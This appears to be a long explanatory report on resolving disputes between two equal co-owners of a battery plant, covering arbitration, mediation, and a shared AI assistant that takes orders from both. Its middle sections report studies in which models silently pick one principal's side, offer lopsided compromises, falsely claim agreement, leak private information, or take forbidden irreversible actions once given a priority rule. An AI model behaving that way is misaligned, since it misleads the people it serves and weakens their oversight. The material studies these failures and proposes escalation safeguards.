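In those experiments the players had to finish bargaining before they submitted their final offers. The American Arbitration Association's default rules have the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves them time to bargain afterwards. Dorobiala and colleagues tested both orders in their game with strong and weak claims. When bargaining came first, the dispute rate was 15 points higher than in ordinary arbitration. When the players exchanged offers first, it was 4 points lower, which is small enough to treat as no difference.

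The order probably matters because once A has submitted $56 million and B $44 million, both know the only two budgets the arbitrator can choose and can compare a compromise with them. People playing for a few dollars, with one settlement offer per game, may behave differently from directors who have worked together for years. Still, if A and B adopt final offers for the budget, they should exchange them at least two weeks before the hearing and schedule a meeting in between.

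### Do the early steps only cause delay?

People who use international arbitration have become less keen on combining it with other methods. In Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, 48% of respondents preferred arbitration together with methods such as mediation, expert determination or dispute boards, down from 59% in 2021. Another 39% preferred arbitration alone. The survey drew on 2,402 questionnaires and 117 interviews, and some interviewees called the other methods a "waste of time".

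Most of the interviewees nevertheless accepted that these methods can reduce costs, especially where the parties have a continuing relationship. The survey measured what people prefer, not how often the steps work. Some of the fall may also be due to a change in who answered, since the number of participants almost doubled. Respondents in Europe preferred arbitration alone, by 51% to 42%, while those in Asia-Pacific preferred the combination, by 50% to 37%.

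Some interviewees worried that an opponent could use an expert or a dispute board to attack their case before the arbitration. This is a disadvantage for a party that wants to keep its best arguments for the hearing. But seeing the weaknesses of both cases early also brings the two sides' estimates of the outcome closer together.

The average delay is easy to justify. A 45-day mediation adds 45 days to every case that fails to settle, but saves about 700 days each time it prevents an arbitration of the ICC's median length. It saves time overall if it prevents more than about 6% of the arbitrations that would otherwise run to an award. Litigation over whether a party skipped the step, as in *C v D*, can cancel out the time saved.

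A party whose opponent gains from delay can do worse than the averages suggest. After the mediation in the example, A would accept $5.5 million and B would pay up to $6 million. Suppose that a settlement would also require B to sell its stake in the rival at once, and that keeping the stake during two years of arbitration would earn B $700,000. B will now pay only $5.3 million, which is less than A will accept. If those two years would also cost A $700,000 in lost sales, A will take as little as $4.8 million. The companies can settle again, but B's ability to delay has lowered the range of possible settlements by $700,000.

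Most of that advantage comes from the two years of arbitration, so removing a 45-day mediation would barely reduce it. A would gain more from a term requiring B to hand over whatever it earned from the stake after A's first notice if the arbitrators later found that B had broken its promise. B would then gain much less from waiting at every step.

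## What do shared AI systems do today when equal principals disagree?

Suppose the battery plant also uses an AI assistant that drafts budgets, keeps maintenance records and can pay suppliers. The finance directors of A and B both give it instructions. At 4 p.m. one Monday, A's director tells it to pay a $2 million deposit on the new production line at the end of the day. Half an hour later, B's director tells it not to.

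Each director is a principal of the assistant, meaning that it acts on their behalf and gives weight to their instructions. They are equal principals on this question because neither has authority over the other. A careful human bookkeeper would probably leave the money where it was and tell both directors why.

### How an assistant comes to have several principals

These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn how to write replies by training on huge amounts of text. Many began as tools for one person at a time, but companies now put them into team workspaces and shared chats. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists group chats among its new products in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

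A person can join a chat with an assistant without becoming one of its principals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an assistant that gathers information from several people for one boss from an assistant whose users each have their own goals. If the plant's assistant asks B's engineers for kiln data so that A can write a report, it is working only for A. It has two principals once both directors can order payments.

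Most training prepares a model to serve one principal. A model reads a conversation as a list of messages, each with a label such as "user", "assistant" or "system" (for standing instructions). The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested did not label users separately, so the software has to write the directors' names into the text under a single "user" label.

Training then teaches the model to give one best reply. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to score replies so that the scores predict those choices:

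P(people prefer reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two replies, and the assistant learns to write replies that score highly. Suppose reply 1 pays the deposit and reply 2 refuses. If half the people prefer each, the two scores are equal, as they would be if nobody had a preference. If 60% prefer payment, r1 exceeds r2 by about 0.41, and the assistant learns to pay. The scores don't show that one director wanted the payment and the other opposed it.

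### The developers' rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. OpenAI trains its models to apply this ranking.

Both finance directors are users, so neither ranks above the other. Within one level, under the Spec, the model should ignore an instruction if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". This is sensible when one person asks for a long report and then wants a short one, but the rule applies in the same way when a second user disagrees with the first.

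Read literally, it means that B wins at 4:30. If A's director repeats the order at 4:45, A wins, so whoever sends the last message before the assistant pays decides what happens to the $2 million. FIDIC's construction contract gives a party 28 days to object before it loses its rights, but here a director could lose because they were in a meeting and couldn't reply before the payment.

Under other parts of the Spec, the assistant should ask clarifying questions where appropriate and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. A model that gave these passages enough weight would stop before paying. The model should also default to inaction if two of OpenAI's most basic principles conflict. The same default would suit the two directors much better than the last-message rule.

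OpenAI has since updated the document, adding principles for teenage users in December 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August 2026 changes, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and candor about what a model can do. Neither update's announcement mentions users who disagree with each other.

The developer can set a rule for such disagreements, because its instructions outrank both users'. A and B could have it add the instruction "Pay a deposit above $1 million only if both finance directors approve." They should also check who the developer is. If A's IT department set up the assistant, A can write instructions that outrank anything B's director types, even though the contract makes the companies equal.

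Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It gives Anthropic the most trust, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users, though not as a strict hierarchy. Unlike OpenAI's last-message rule, it covers cases with several users. An operator can tell Claude how to rank them, or give them authority over different matters, such as design for one and resources for another. This works if the plant's owners have divided their responsibilities, but it doesn't settle a dispute over the budget, where both directors have the same authority.

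Written rules are also only a partial guide to how models behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target and says OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match it.

### Two equal roles in one prompt

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far on instructions of equal standing. The researchers gave each of five small to mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas, such as a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest price, a risk-taker and a cautious person, or a conservative and a progressive. Both personas were in the same standing instructions, with no rule about which took priority.

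For each of eight pairs of personas, the models answered 20 ordinary requests, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. Half of the requests favored one persona and half the other. The researchers combined the personas in three ways, put them in both orders and repeated each request three times, for 14,400 planned answers. They also asked the models directly whether the two personas were compatible. Another model then labeled the answers.

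| | Asked whether the personas are compatible | Doing an ordinary task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer states that both cannot be satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| Answer mentions a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Answer mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models could therefore recognize nearly all of the conflicts, but half of their task answers did not mention the conflict. The model took one side in 45% of task answers, blended the two sides into a single position in 30%, and presented each side's view separately in 23%. In the remaining 2%, it declined to answer or asked which persona to follow, which is closest to what the careful bookkeeper would do.

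The labeling model classified 35% of the compromises as leaning towards one persona, and a second labeling model classified 54% that way. The exact share is uncertain, but by both counts many answers only looked balanced. In the buyer and seller pair, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. A seller reading one of these might mistake it for a fair compromise.

The models also gave both views in turn more often when the prompt named the personas separately, and took a side more often when it merged their traits into one description. About 28% of the answers would have to change category for one version's results to match another's, compared with 3% for simple rewordings. Software that summarizes two directors' messages before passing them on might therefore change which of them the assistant follows.

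However, the experiment used two personas in one prompt, rather than two people who stood to lose $2 million and could object to the answer. The prompts also told the model to respond as a single person with both sets of traits, so a model that didn't mention the conflict was partly following instructions. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would hide a disagreement between A and B. The results do show that a model can fail to mention a conflict that it can identify when asked.

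### Does the model tell anyone?

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap without personas. The researchers wrote contradictory instructions, such as a request for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms.

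When the researchers simply asked it to carry out instructions containing one or two conflicts, it told the user about the problem in 45% of cases: it asked for clarification in 36%, and made its own choice and said so in 9%. This was the best result among the models tested. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, went ahead without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases.

One remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. This prompt raised the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o asked for clarification from 1% to 96%, but the model also asked in 40% of the cases without a conflict. If one in ten instructions at the battery plant conflicted with another, then out of 1,000 instructions the assistant would correctly query 96 and needlessly query 360. Almost four in five of its questions would be false alarms, and the directors would soon stop reading them.

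In He and colleagues' tests, a single user wrote both halves of the contradiction and could resolve it with one reply. If the assistant asks A's director whether to pay the deposit, it will get a clear answer, but B will still disagree. So it has to ask both directors, and somebody has to decide what happens if their answers differ.

### The effect of who speaks first

If a model picks a side without mentioning it, the choice may depend on something as minor as message order. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *Position, Role or Label?* with WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as different ways to capitalize the same field name. They ran it on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them both with and without a reasoning step before the answer.

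In one experiment, an instruction from the user conflicted with a note saved from an earlier session. The researchers put the instruction and the note in one message or in two separate messages, and varied their order. The table shows results for three of the models and includes only replies that followed one of the two.

| Model | First line wins, both in one message | First line wins, separate messages |
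| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning step | 87% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | 75% | 53% |

Every model usually followed the first line when both lines were in one message, but this preference was much weaker when they were in two. If the same held for equal users, an assistant running on Qwen3.5-9B would usually obey B in a group chat, because B wrote second. If somebody pasted the same exchange into a single message, the assistant would usually obey A, and neither director would have reason to expect the change.

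The results for gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's own models, also fit poorly with the last-message rule. The saved note arrived under the "user" label, so under that rule the model should have followed the later line, but it followed the first slightly more often. However, the note itself was labeled as coming from an earlier session, which may have led the model to discount it in either position.

He and colleagues found the opposite within a single message, where later requirements were more likely to prevail. The two studies tested different models on different kinds of instruction, so both findings may be right. A user can't count on a general rule about whether to speak first or last.

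In the tests with two conflicting sources, when the models followed one instruction and dropped the other, at most 2.92% of their replies flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for set phrases, which would miss unusual wording, but probably not often enough to change the finding that such replies were rare.

### Several people, but not equals

Yang and colleagues tested models with separate, named users. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, covers 26 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. In its instruction test, a chief executive might order a halt to work on a new product while an engineer asks to continue. Each user has an authority level from 1 to 10, and the prompt instructs the model to favor the user with the higher level.

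Two of the stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, both scored 96.9 out of 100 at selecting the right instructions. Conflict still made those instructions harder to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the users' requests were compatible to 86.8% when they clashed. However, the test always supplies a rule for deciding who wins, which the two finance directors don't have.

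In one follow-up test, which is more relevant to equal principals, the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior titles and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. A model like that might favor A's chief executive over B's plant manager even if the contract gave them an equal say.

In Muses-Bench, users are equals only in the meeting-scheduling task, where the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 69.4%. When the researchers let a single organizer speak for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they compared. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people, not from the scheduling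 itself.

When a participant named Rupert said he could not meet at 10:30 on Wednesday, Llama 3 70B, an older model, wrote that the group had agreed on 10:30 and that the time worked for Rupert too. This failure resembles the lopsided compromises in Lee and colleagues' study. At the plant, the equivalent would be a message telling both directors that they had agreed on the deposit when they had not.

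Scheduling disagreements are still much easier to resolve than the budget disagreement. The participants all want to meet, and the model succeeds only if it finds a time. Correctly reporting that two people cannot agree does not count as success.

The benchmark also tests whether a model keeps restricted information from people who have no right to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. If B's director had privately told the assistant that B would accept a $50 million budget, A's director might learn this by asking repeatedly.

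### The missing experiment

None of these four studies gives two named people equal authority over one decision and has them issue incompatible orders. Muses-Bench uses separate people but ranks them whenever their instructions clash, and the equal standing in Lee and colleagues' study is not between separate people. Lee and colleagues tested no large models, and Laddha and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download. Developers have since released stronger models, whose behavior is hard to predict from these results because the tested models differed so much. Given the same contradictory instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about the conflict in 45% of cases, while GPT-4o almost never did.

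Researchers could run the experiment without much difficulty by giving an assistant the deposit dispute and recording whether it pays, whether it stops, and whether it tells both directors. They could then swap the order of the messages, change the directors' titles, and compare a payment with a draft that anyone can undo. The experiment should also run for many rounds, because a director who writes ten times a day may gradually get more of what they want than one who writes once a week. Yang and colleagues suspect that models favor frequent or assertive users, but they did not test this between equals.

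In the meantime, A and B can take advantage of models' ability to recognize objections they don't mention unprompted. Before any payment above $1 million, the developer could have the assistant answer whether either finance director has objected to it. Asking only about large payments keeps false alarms few enough to tolerate. If the answer is yes, the assistant should hold the payment and refer the dispute to a person. The software that releases the money should enforce this, in case the assistant gets the answer wrong.

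## Could an AI system mediate or decide the conflict itself?

The plant's assistant could help the two finance directors reach a deal, or decide for itself whether to pay the $2 million, rather than only holding the money and referring the dispute to a person. Deciding is much riskier than mediating, because neither director could reject the result.

### Experiments with AI mediators

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that people discussing political questions preferred statements of common ground written by their AI system, the Habermas Machine, to those written by human mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediation with 164 people recruited online to play a seller whose customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and complained that the wrong one had arrived. The two sides had to settle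 whether the customer got a refund, whether each would withdraw a hostile review, and who would apologize.

GPT-4o played every buyer so that enough of the disputes would turn angry. Each seller divided 100 points among the four issues and could earn a bonus for winning the ones they valued most. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had one of 50 other online recruits as mediator, and the rest had none. In the AI version, a small model rated the need for help from 1 to 10 after each message, and GPT-5 wrote to both sides if the rating was above 7.

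| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Share of chances to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | None |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a message (0 to 1) | 0.24, then 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |

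The differences in walkaways may be due to chance. The gap between the AI and human mediators was 11 percentage points, but with about 50 disputes in each group, it would have to be roughly 19 points to be convincing.

The result on emotion is stronger. For the group with no mediator, the researchers measured emotion at the points where the AI would have spoken, and the sellers did not calm down significantly on their own. However, another model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03). All three counted towards negative emotion.

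Hale and Gratch also asked whether the mediators helped the two sides find trades that benefited both. They measured the room for such trades as:

potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

Here b and s are the lists of points that the buyer and the seller put on each issue. The result is 0 if their priorities are in the same proportions and rises towards 1 as they diverge. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund. A seller with the average priorities in the study also cared most about the refund, so the potential is about 0.08. If a seller instead put 70 points on removing the buyer's review and 10 on each other issue, the potential would be 0.59, and the seller could offer a refund in exchange for removing the review.

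The AI mediators' advantage in total points grew with this potential, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The messages suggest how an advantage could arise. One AI mediator offered a choice between a full refund on return of the jersey and a partial refund with both reviews updated, while a human mediator told the parties that they would both have to compromise.

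The human mediators were untrained, and their disputes ended in walkaways slightly more often than disputes with no mediator at all. The AI's better results are therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with the professionals in CEDR's survey. Both the human and AI mediators could also see how many points each side had put on each issue. A real mediator has to find this out from people with reasons to hide it. B's finance director, for instance, would not announce that B could accept a $50 million budget.

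In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI models play both the parties and the mediators in simulations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. Legal experts compared 20 of the simulated mediations with human ones on 18 points and rated the two equal on most. On awareness of fairness, the experts preferred the human mediation in 25% of cases and the simulated one in 10%. This shows that a model can produce a realistic mediation, but not that real people would settle.

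Even so, A and B would risk little by trying an AI mediator on small disputes. In the earlier small-dispute example, a $50,000 mediation had to prevent one in four $200,000 arbitrations to pay for itself. If two managers spent $5,000 of their time with an AI mediator and no lawyers, it would have to prevent only one in 40.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem if the mediator is the plant's own assistant. A human mediator leaves when the mediation ends, but the assistant goes back to working for both directors and might use what B told it in private when it drafts A's next budget. A and B should therefore run the mediation in a separate session and keep its contents out of the assistant's memory.

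### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to the association (AAA-ICDR, 2025), the system handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and only if the parties opt in. The association trained it on past AAA construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples.

The parties submit their documents, the system summarizes their claims and evidence, and the parties comment on the summaries. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their case, and this step lets them check that it has been understood before the decision. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the product as a supervised workflow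 in which the human remains responsible for the decision.

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA expects a case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. Aceris Law reports an AAA projection of 25% to 30%, along with cost savings of 30% to 50%. These forecasts come from the AAA, which sells the system, and they compare it with a simple procedure that is already fast, not with an ICC arbitration, which takes two years.

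AAA-ICDR's launch announcement mentions testing for accuracy but gives no error rate. A useful test would give the same closed cases to the system and to two human arbitrators working separately, and check whether the system disagrees with the arbitrators more often than the arbitrators disagree with each other. The AAA could also publish how often its human reviewers change a draft's result. If they almost never do, either the drafts are very good or the reviewers are not checking them carefully enough.

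The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Using AI may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it.

None of the plant's three disputes fits the product well. The kiln dispute comes closest, but someone has to test the powder. In the exclusivity dispute, A wants to cross-examine B's managers, and the budget dispute doesn't involve construction law.

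### Does an award need a human author?

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because it concluded that software had done the arbitrator's job. Osman, which provides adult care housing, had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body. Its contract had an escalation clause that required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The health body gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice came in August 2024, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

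The arbitrator's own reasoning relied on an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. Judge Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI and failed to check the result. He annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

Sheehan gave several reasons why arbitrators must write their own decisions. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity. Writing out the reasons often reveals that a first impression was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They may still use research assistants, translators and AI tools, as long as they keep control of the reasoning.

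The false citations proved that nobody had checked them, but they were weaker evidence that software had made the decision, since an arbitrator could reach a conclusion alone and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. Sheehan nevertheless called delegation the inevitable conclusion, because every authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious. He also thought a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. But he said AI use or a false citation would not always invalidate an award.

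The arbitrator may have been right about the deadline, since Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the court considered the 90-day limit valid. Osman could therefore lose again before a new arbitrator, but the parties were still entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this is apparently the first time a state court has annulled an award drafted by AI. Quebec's rule on procedure closely resembles those in the New York Convention and the Model Law, so the court's reasoning could influence courts elsewhere.

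An American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, might have come first. A claimant who had lost to the games company Valve said the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the award arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the holidays. The claimant alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past, and that the award contained statements that were not in evidence, including one that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror content.

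The claimant's side had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and its output suggested that AI had. Valve replied that this was the only evidence, and that the claimant's own lawyers had cited a case for words that do not appear in it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), the judge dismissed the case in December 2025 because too little money was at stake for a federal court, and did not rule on the use of AI.

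Invented cases made the Quebec challenge easy to prove. As models stop inventing cases, a party will find it harder to show that an arbitrator delegated the decision, even if the arbitrator delegated it just as completely. This makes disclosure more important. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA, in its guidance, tells arbitrators to disclose the AI tools they use, verify the output and exercise their own judgment.

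Neither court had to consider a case in which two companies knowingly appointed an AI system with no human arbitrator. Sheehan's respect for the parties' choice favors enforcing such an agreement, but his worry that people would lose confidence in justice if they thought a machine had decided a case counts against it. Until a court rules on this, a party that may need to seize assets abroad should want a human to make the final decision and sign the award.

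### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act does not ban AI from arbitration, but it classifies some uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. The category covers systems meant to help a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and systems used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as law professor Appleton explains in *The Deadline Moved. Six Things Did Not* (2026), so an arbitration that starts now could still be running when they begin.

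The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not treat tools that only search for or organize documents as high-risk. A tool that suggests relevant precedents for a particular case, or draws legal conclusions from them, would probably be high-risk. The Act's preamble states that final decision-making in courts "must remain a human-driven activity".

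The draft also treats arbitration institutions as bodies that resolve disputes. Sixteen arbitration organizations, including the ICC and the LCIA, objected in the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026). They argued that institutions only administer cases, so the duties should apply to a system an arbitrator uses to decide, not to one an institution uses for scheduling.

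Appleton agrees, but points out that an institution can also build a system that drafts awards, as the AAA has. The institution would then have duties as the system's provider, and an arbitrator who adopts the draft would have duties as its user. He also argues that a human signature alone should not take such a system out of the high-risk category. That seems right, since otherwise arbitrators could avoid the rules by signing drafts they had barely checked.

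It is less clear whether mediation is covered. Appleton quotes the draft as defining alternative dispute resolution as "adjudicating a dispute out of court", and a mediator does not adjudicate. The 16 organizations nevertheless thought mediation might be covered where its outcome has legal effects.

### Should an assistant judge between the people it serves?

A judge is normally a stranger to both sides, but the plant's assistant works for A and B every day. The objections to letting it judge between them concern neutrality, consent, accountability and appeal.

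A decider can serve both sides and still be impartial. Karl Loos advised both Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley, and the Delaware court still upheld their agreement to let him break ties. An assistant that owes the two companies the same service is in a similar position. In practice, though, it may favor one director without disclosing it, and A's IT department may control its instructions. It might also have to judge its own work, such as a maintenance record it kept for the kiln or a budget it drafted for A. Engineers under FIDIC contracts faced a similar objection, and those contracts now let either party take the engineer's decisions to an independent board.

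Consent is easier to fix. The companies installed the assistant to draft budgets and pay suppliers, which doesn't mean they agreed to let it settle their disputes. They could agree to that in writing, as the AAA's users do. But the assistant's provider can replace the model with a new version overnight, leaving A and B with a different decision-maker from the one they chose. Their agreement should name the version and let either company object to a change before the next dispute.

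An AI system is harder to hold accountable than a human. A human arbitrator who decides carelessly may get no more appointments, and a careless expert may have to pay damages. A model has no career or money to lose, and its supplier's terms may exclude liability for a bad decision. Having a person sign the decision gives the parties someone to hold responsible, but only if that person has time to study the dispute. Much of the time an AI arbitrator saves is time a human would have spent reading and thinking, so requiring this review limits the savings.

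Human arbitrators' mistakes of law usually stand, and an expert's mistakes often do too, which weakens the objection about appeal. The parties can also check an AI system in a way they can't check a human, by submitting the same case again with the companies' names swapped and their arguments in the opposite order. If the system awards the money to whoever comes first, they know not to trust it. Passing this test would not mean the decision is correct, but it is an easy way to rule out some kinds of bias.

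The case for letting the assistant decide is that it is fast, cheap, consistent and already informed. Its speed and low cost may be enough for a disputed $3,000 invoice, since any human decider could cost more than the invoice. Its consistency needs testing, because message order changed the models' answers in a study by Laddha and colleagues.

The assistant can draw on the kiln's history and the sales forecasts, which is its main advantage as a judge. Its most serious defect is that it can also draw on private messages from each director. If it rules against B partly because of something A's director typed in March, B will have had no chance to answer it. Arbitrators must decide on material that both sides have seen, so a human who has mediated a dispute and is then asked to arbitrate it has the same difficulty.

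### Would a separate AI system be better?

A separate system, run by an institution such as the AAA and given only the documents that both companies have seen, would avoid several of these problems. It would have no private messages and would not be judging its own earlier work, and neither company could write its instructions. A and B would also have to appoint it deliberately, which would mostly settle the question of consent.

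It would still have no reputation or money at stake. If it ran on the same underlying model as the plant's assistant, it might also share the assistant's blind spots and could find the assistant's drafts persuasive for the same reasons the assistant wrote them. A different developer's model would be safer, though models trained on much the same text may make some of the same mistakes.

A and B could also appoint the system as an expert instead of an arbitrator. Since an expert's power comes from the contract, the contract might treat the system's answer much like a meter reading. This might avoid the question of whether an arbitrator has to be human, though a court could still refuse to accept it. In *Veba*, a result did not bind the parties because the inspectors had used a different test from the one in the contract, which suggests that the contract should specify the model, its instructions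 and the documents it receives.

This would suit small disputes with a clear standard, such as whether an invoice matches an agreed price list, if either company had 14 days to appeal the answer to a person. The dispute over exclusivity would still need a human tribunal that can question B's managers. For the budget, A and B could ask the system how likely demand is to hold up. But different models could give different answers, so choosing the model might be as contentious as choosing a market analyst.

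## How could a shared AI system pass unresolved conflicts to human arbiters?

Suppose the plant's assistant also schedules work on the kiln. The chemist has found that the powder fails the specification, so B has to repair the kiln. On Monday 2 August 2027, A's operations director tells the assistant to shut the kiln for eight weeks from 6 September so that engineers can redesign it. Ninety minutes later, B's operations director tells the assistant to shut it for only two weeks from the same date, have the worn lining replaced and restart production.

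If the assistant picks a schedule, it becomes a judge between the two companies it serves. It could instead follow its own escalation clause, which would end with a human arbiter. An arbiter here means any outsider with the power to decide, such as an expert or an arbitrator.

### The kiln dispute, step by step

| Date | Step | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August | Detect the conflict | The assistant compares the orders and finds that they diverge on 20 September, when B wants the kiln running and A wants it shut |
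| 2 August | Tell both principals | It sends both directors the same notice, quoting both orders in full |
| 2 August | Apply the interim rule | It books the two weeks that both directors want and commits to nothing after 20 September |
| 9 August | Deadline for agreement | The directors have not agreed |
| 20 August | Deadline for mediation | A human mediator has met both directors, without a settlement |
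| 23 August | Sort the question | The assistant proposes splitting the dispute into technical, legal and business questions, and both directors accept |
| 23 August | Send it to the arbiter | A kiln engineer named in the contract receives the technical question and has 21 days to answer |
| 13 September | Receive the answer | The engineer reports that a new lining alone should cut impurities to 17 parts per million |
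| 20 September | Carry out the answer | The assistant restarts production |

The technical question is whether a new lining would bring the powder below 20 parts per million. The legal question, for the arbitrators, is whether B's duty to repair the kiln could include redesigning it. A may also want the redesign because it would increase output. Whether to redesign the kiln for that reason is a business question, which nobody outside the companies can decide unless the contract allows it.

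Asking the engineer first makes sense because the answer may make the legal question unnecessary. If a new lining is enough, A has little basis for demanding a redesign as a repair, though it can still propose one in next year's budget.

If the engineer had predicted 22 parts per million, restarting the kiln would only have produced more failing powder. The interim rule could then let the redesign go ahead while arbitrators decide who pays for it, much as a party under FIDIC's form must obey a board's decision while challenging it.

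The interim rule is easy to apply here because the two orders have two weeks in common. When orders have nothing in common, the assistant should normally leave things as they are and avoid anything it cannot undo. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from irreversible harm down to errors that are easy to check. A and B could sort the assistant's tasks the same way, so that it holds a disputed payment but still circulates a disputed draft.

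### Which parts already exist?

The procedure fails at the first step if the assistant doesn't report the conflict. The models tested by Lee and colleagues differed widely in how readily they did this. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged nearly every conflict when asked directly but rarely did so during a task, while Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to raise one unprompted.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models as agents that could use software tools as well as write. In its 52 scenarios, a saved memory and a stored set of instructions had equal standing but required incompatible actions. The agents disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89% of 1,383 runs. They had no higher authority to follow, as in a deadlock between two directors, though a conflict between stored texts differs from one between people with money at stake.

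Adding a rule about which source took priority improved compliance on the stronger models but never eliminated failures. One model that had consistently refused to take forbidden, irreversible actions complied 90% of the time once the rule was added. A and B should therefore be careful about solving the problem with a line in the assistant's instructions such as "follow B on maintenance".

A safer method is to have ordinary software compare the orders before the assistant acts. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol that does this for agents serving different people. Each agent announces what it plans to do and which resources it will use. If two plans overlap, a coordinating program issues a conflict report, which each side can mark as seen, accepted or disputed. Either side can then escalate the dispute to an arbiter. If no decision is made within a time limit, the program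 freezes the disputed resource so that nobody can change it.

MPAC comes closest to what A and B need, because it is designed for conflicts between independent principals, which no single person can settle. The principals have to agree, apply a policy they set in advance, or go to an arbiter they have both accepted. The plant has one shared assistant instead of two agents, but the coordinating program could treat each director's order as an announced plan for the kiln.

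The evidence for MPAC comes mostly from demonstrations. In one, two agents wanted to edit the same code, and both concluded that the security fix should go first. In another, the arbiter was an AI model rather than a person. Qian and colleagues also report that in a code review by three agents, the time lost to coordination fell from 69 seconds to 3 with MPAC. This was a single run, and the agents in the comparison had to work one after another, so it shows little about how directors would behave in a dispute over a kiln.

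*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes software that can interrupt an agent at any point. One of its six interruptions, "Escalate", suspends the agent and sends the decision to an adjudicator with higher authority, who may be a human. Another, "Defer", makes the agent wait for a condition until a deadline, which would suit the week A and B have to reach agreement. "Rollback" reverses an action where possible, but Tallam points out that nobody can unsend an email. The working prototype covers only the part that makes the decisions, and nobody has tested the whole design on a live agent.

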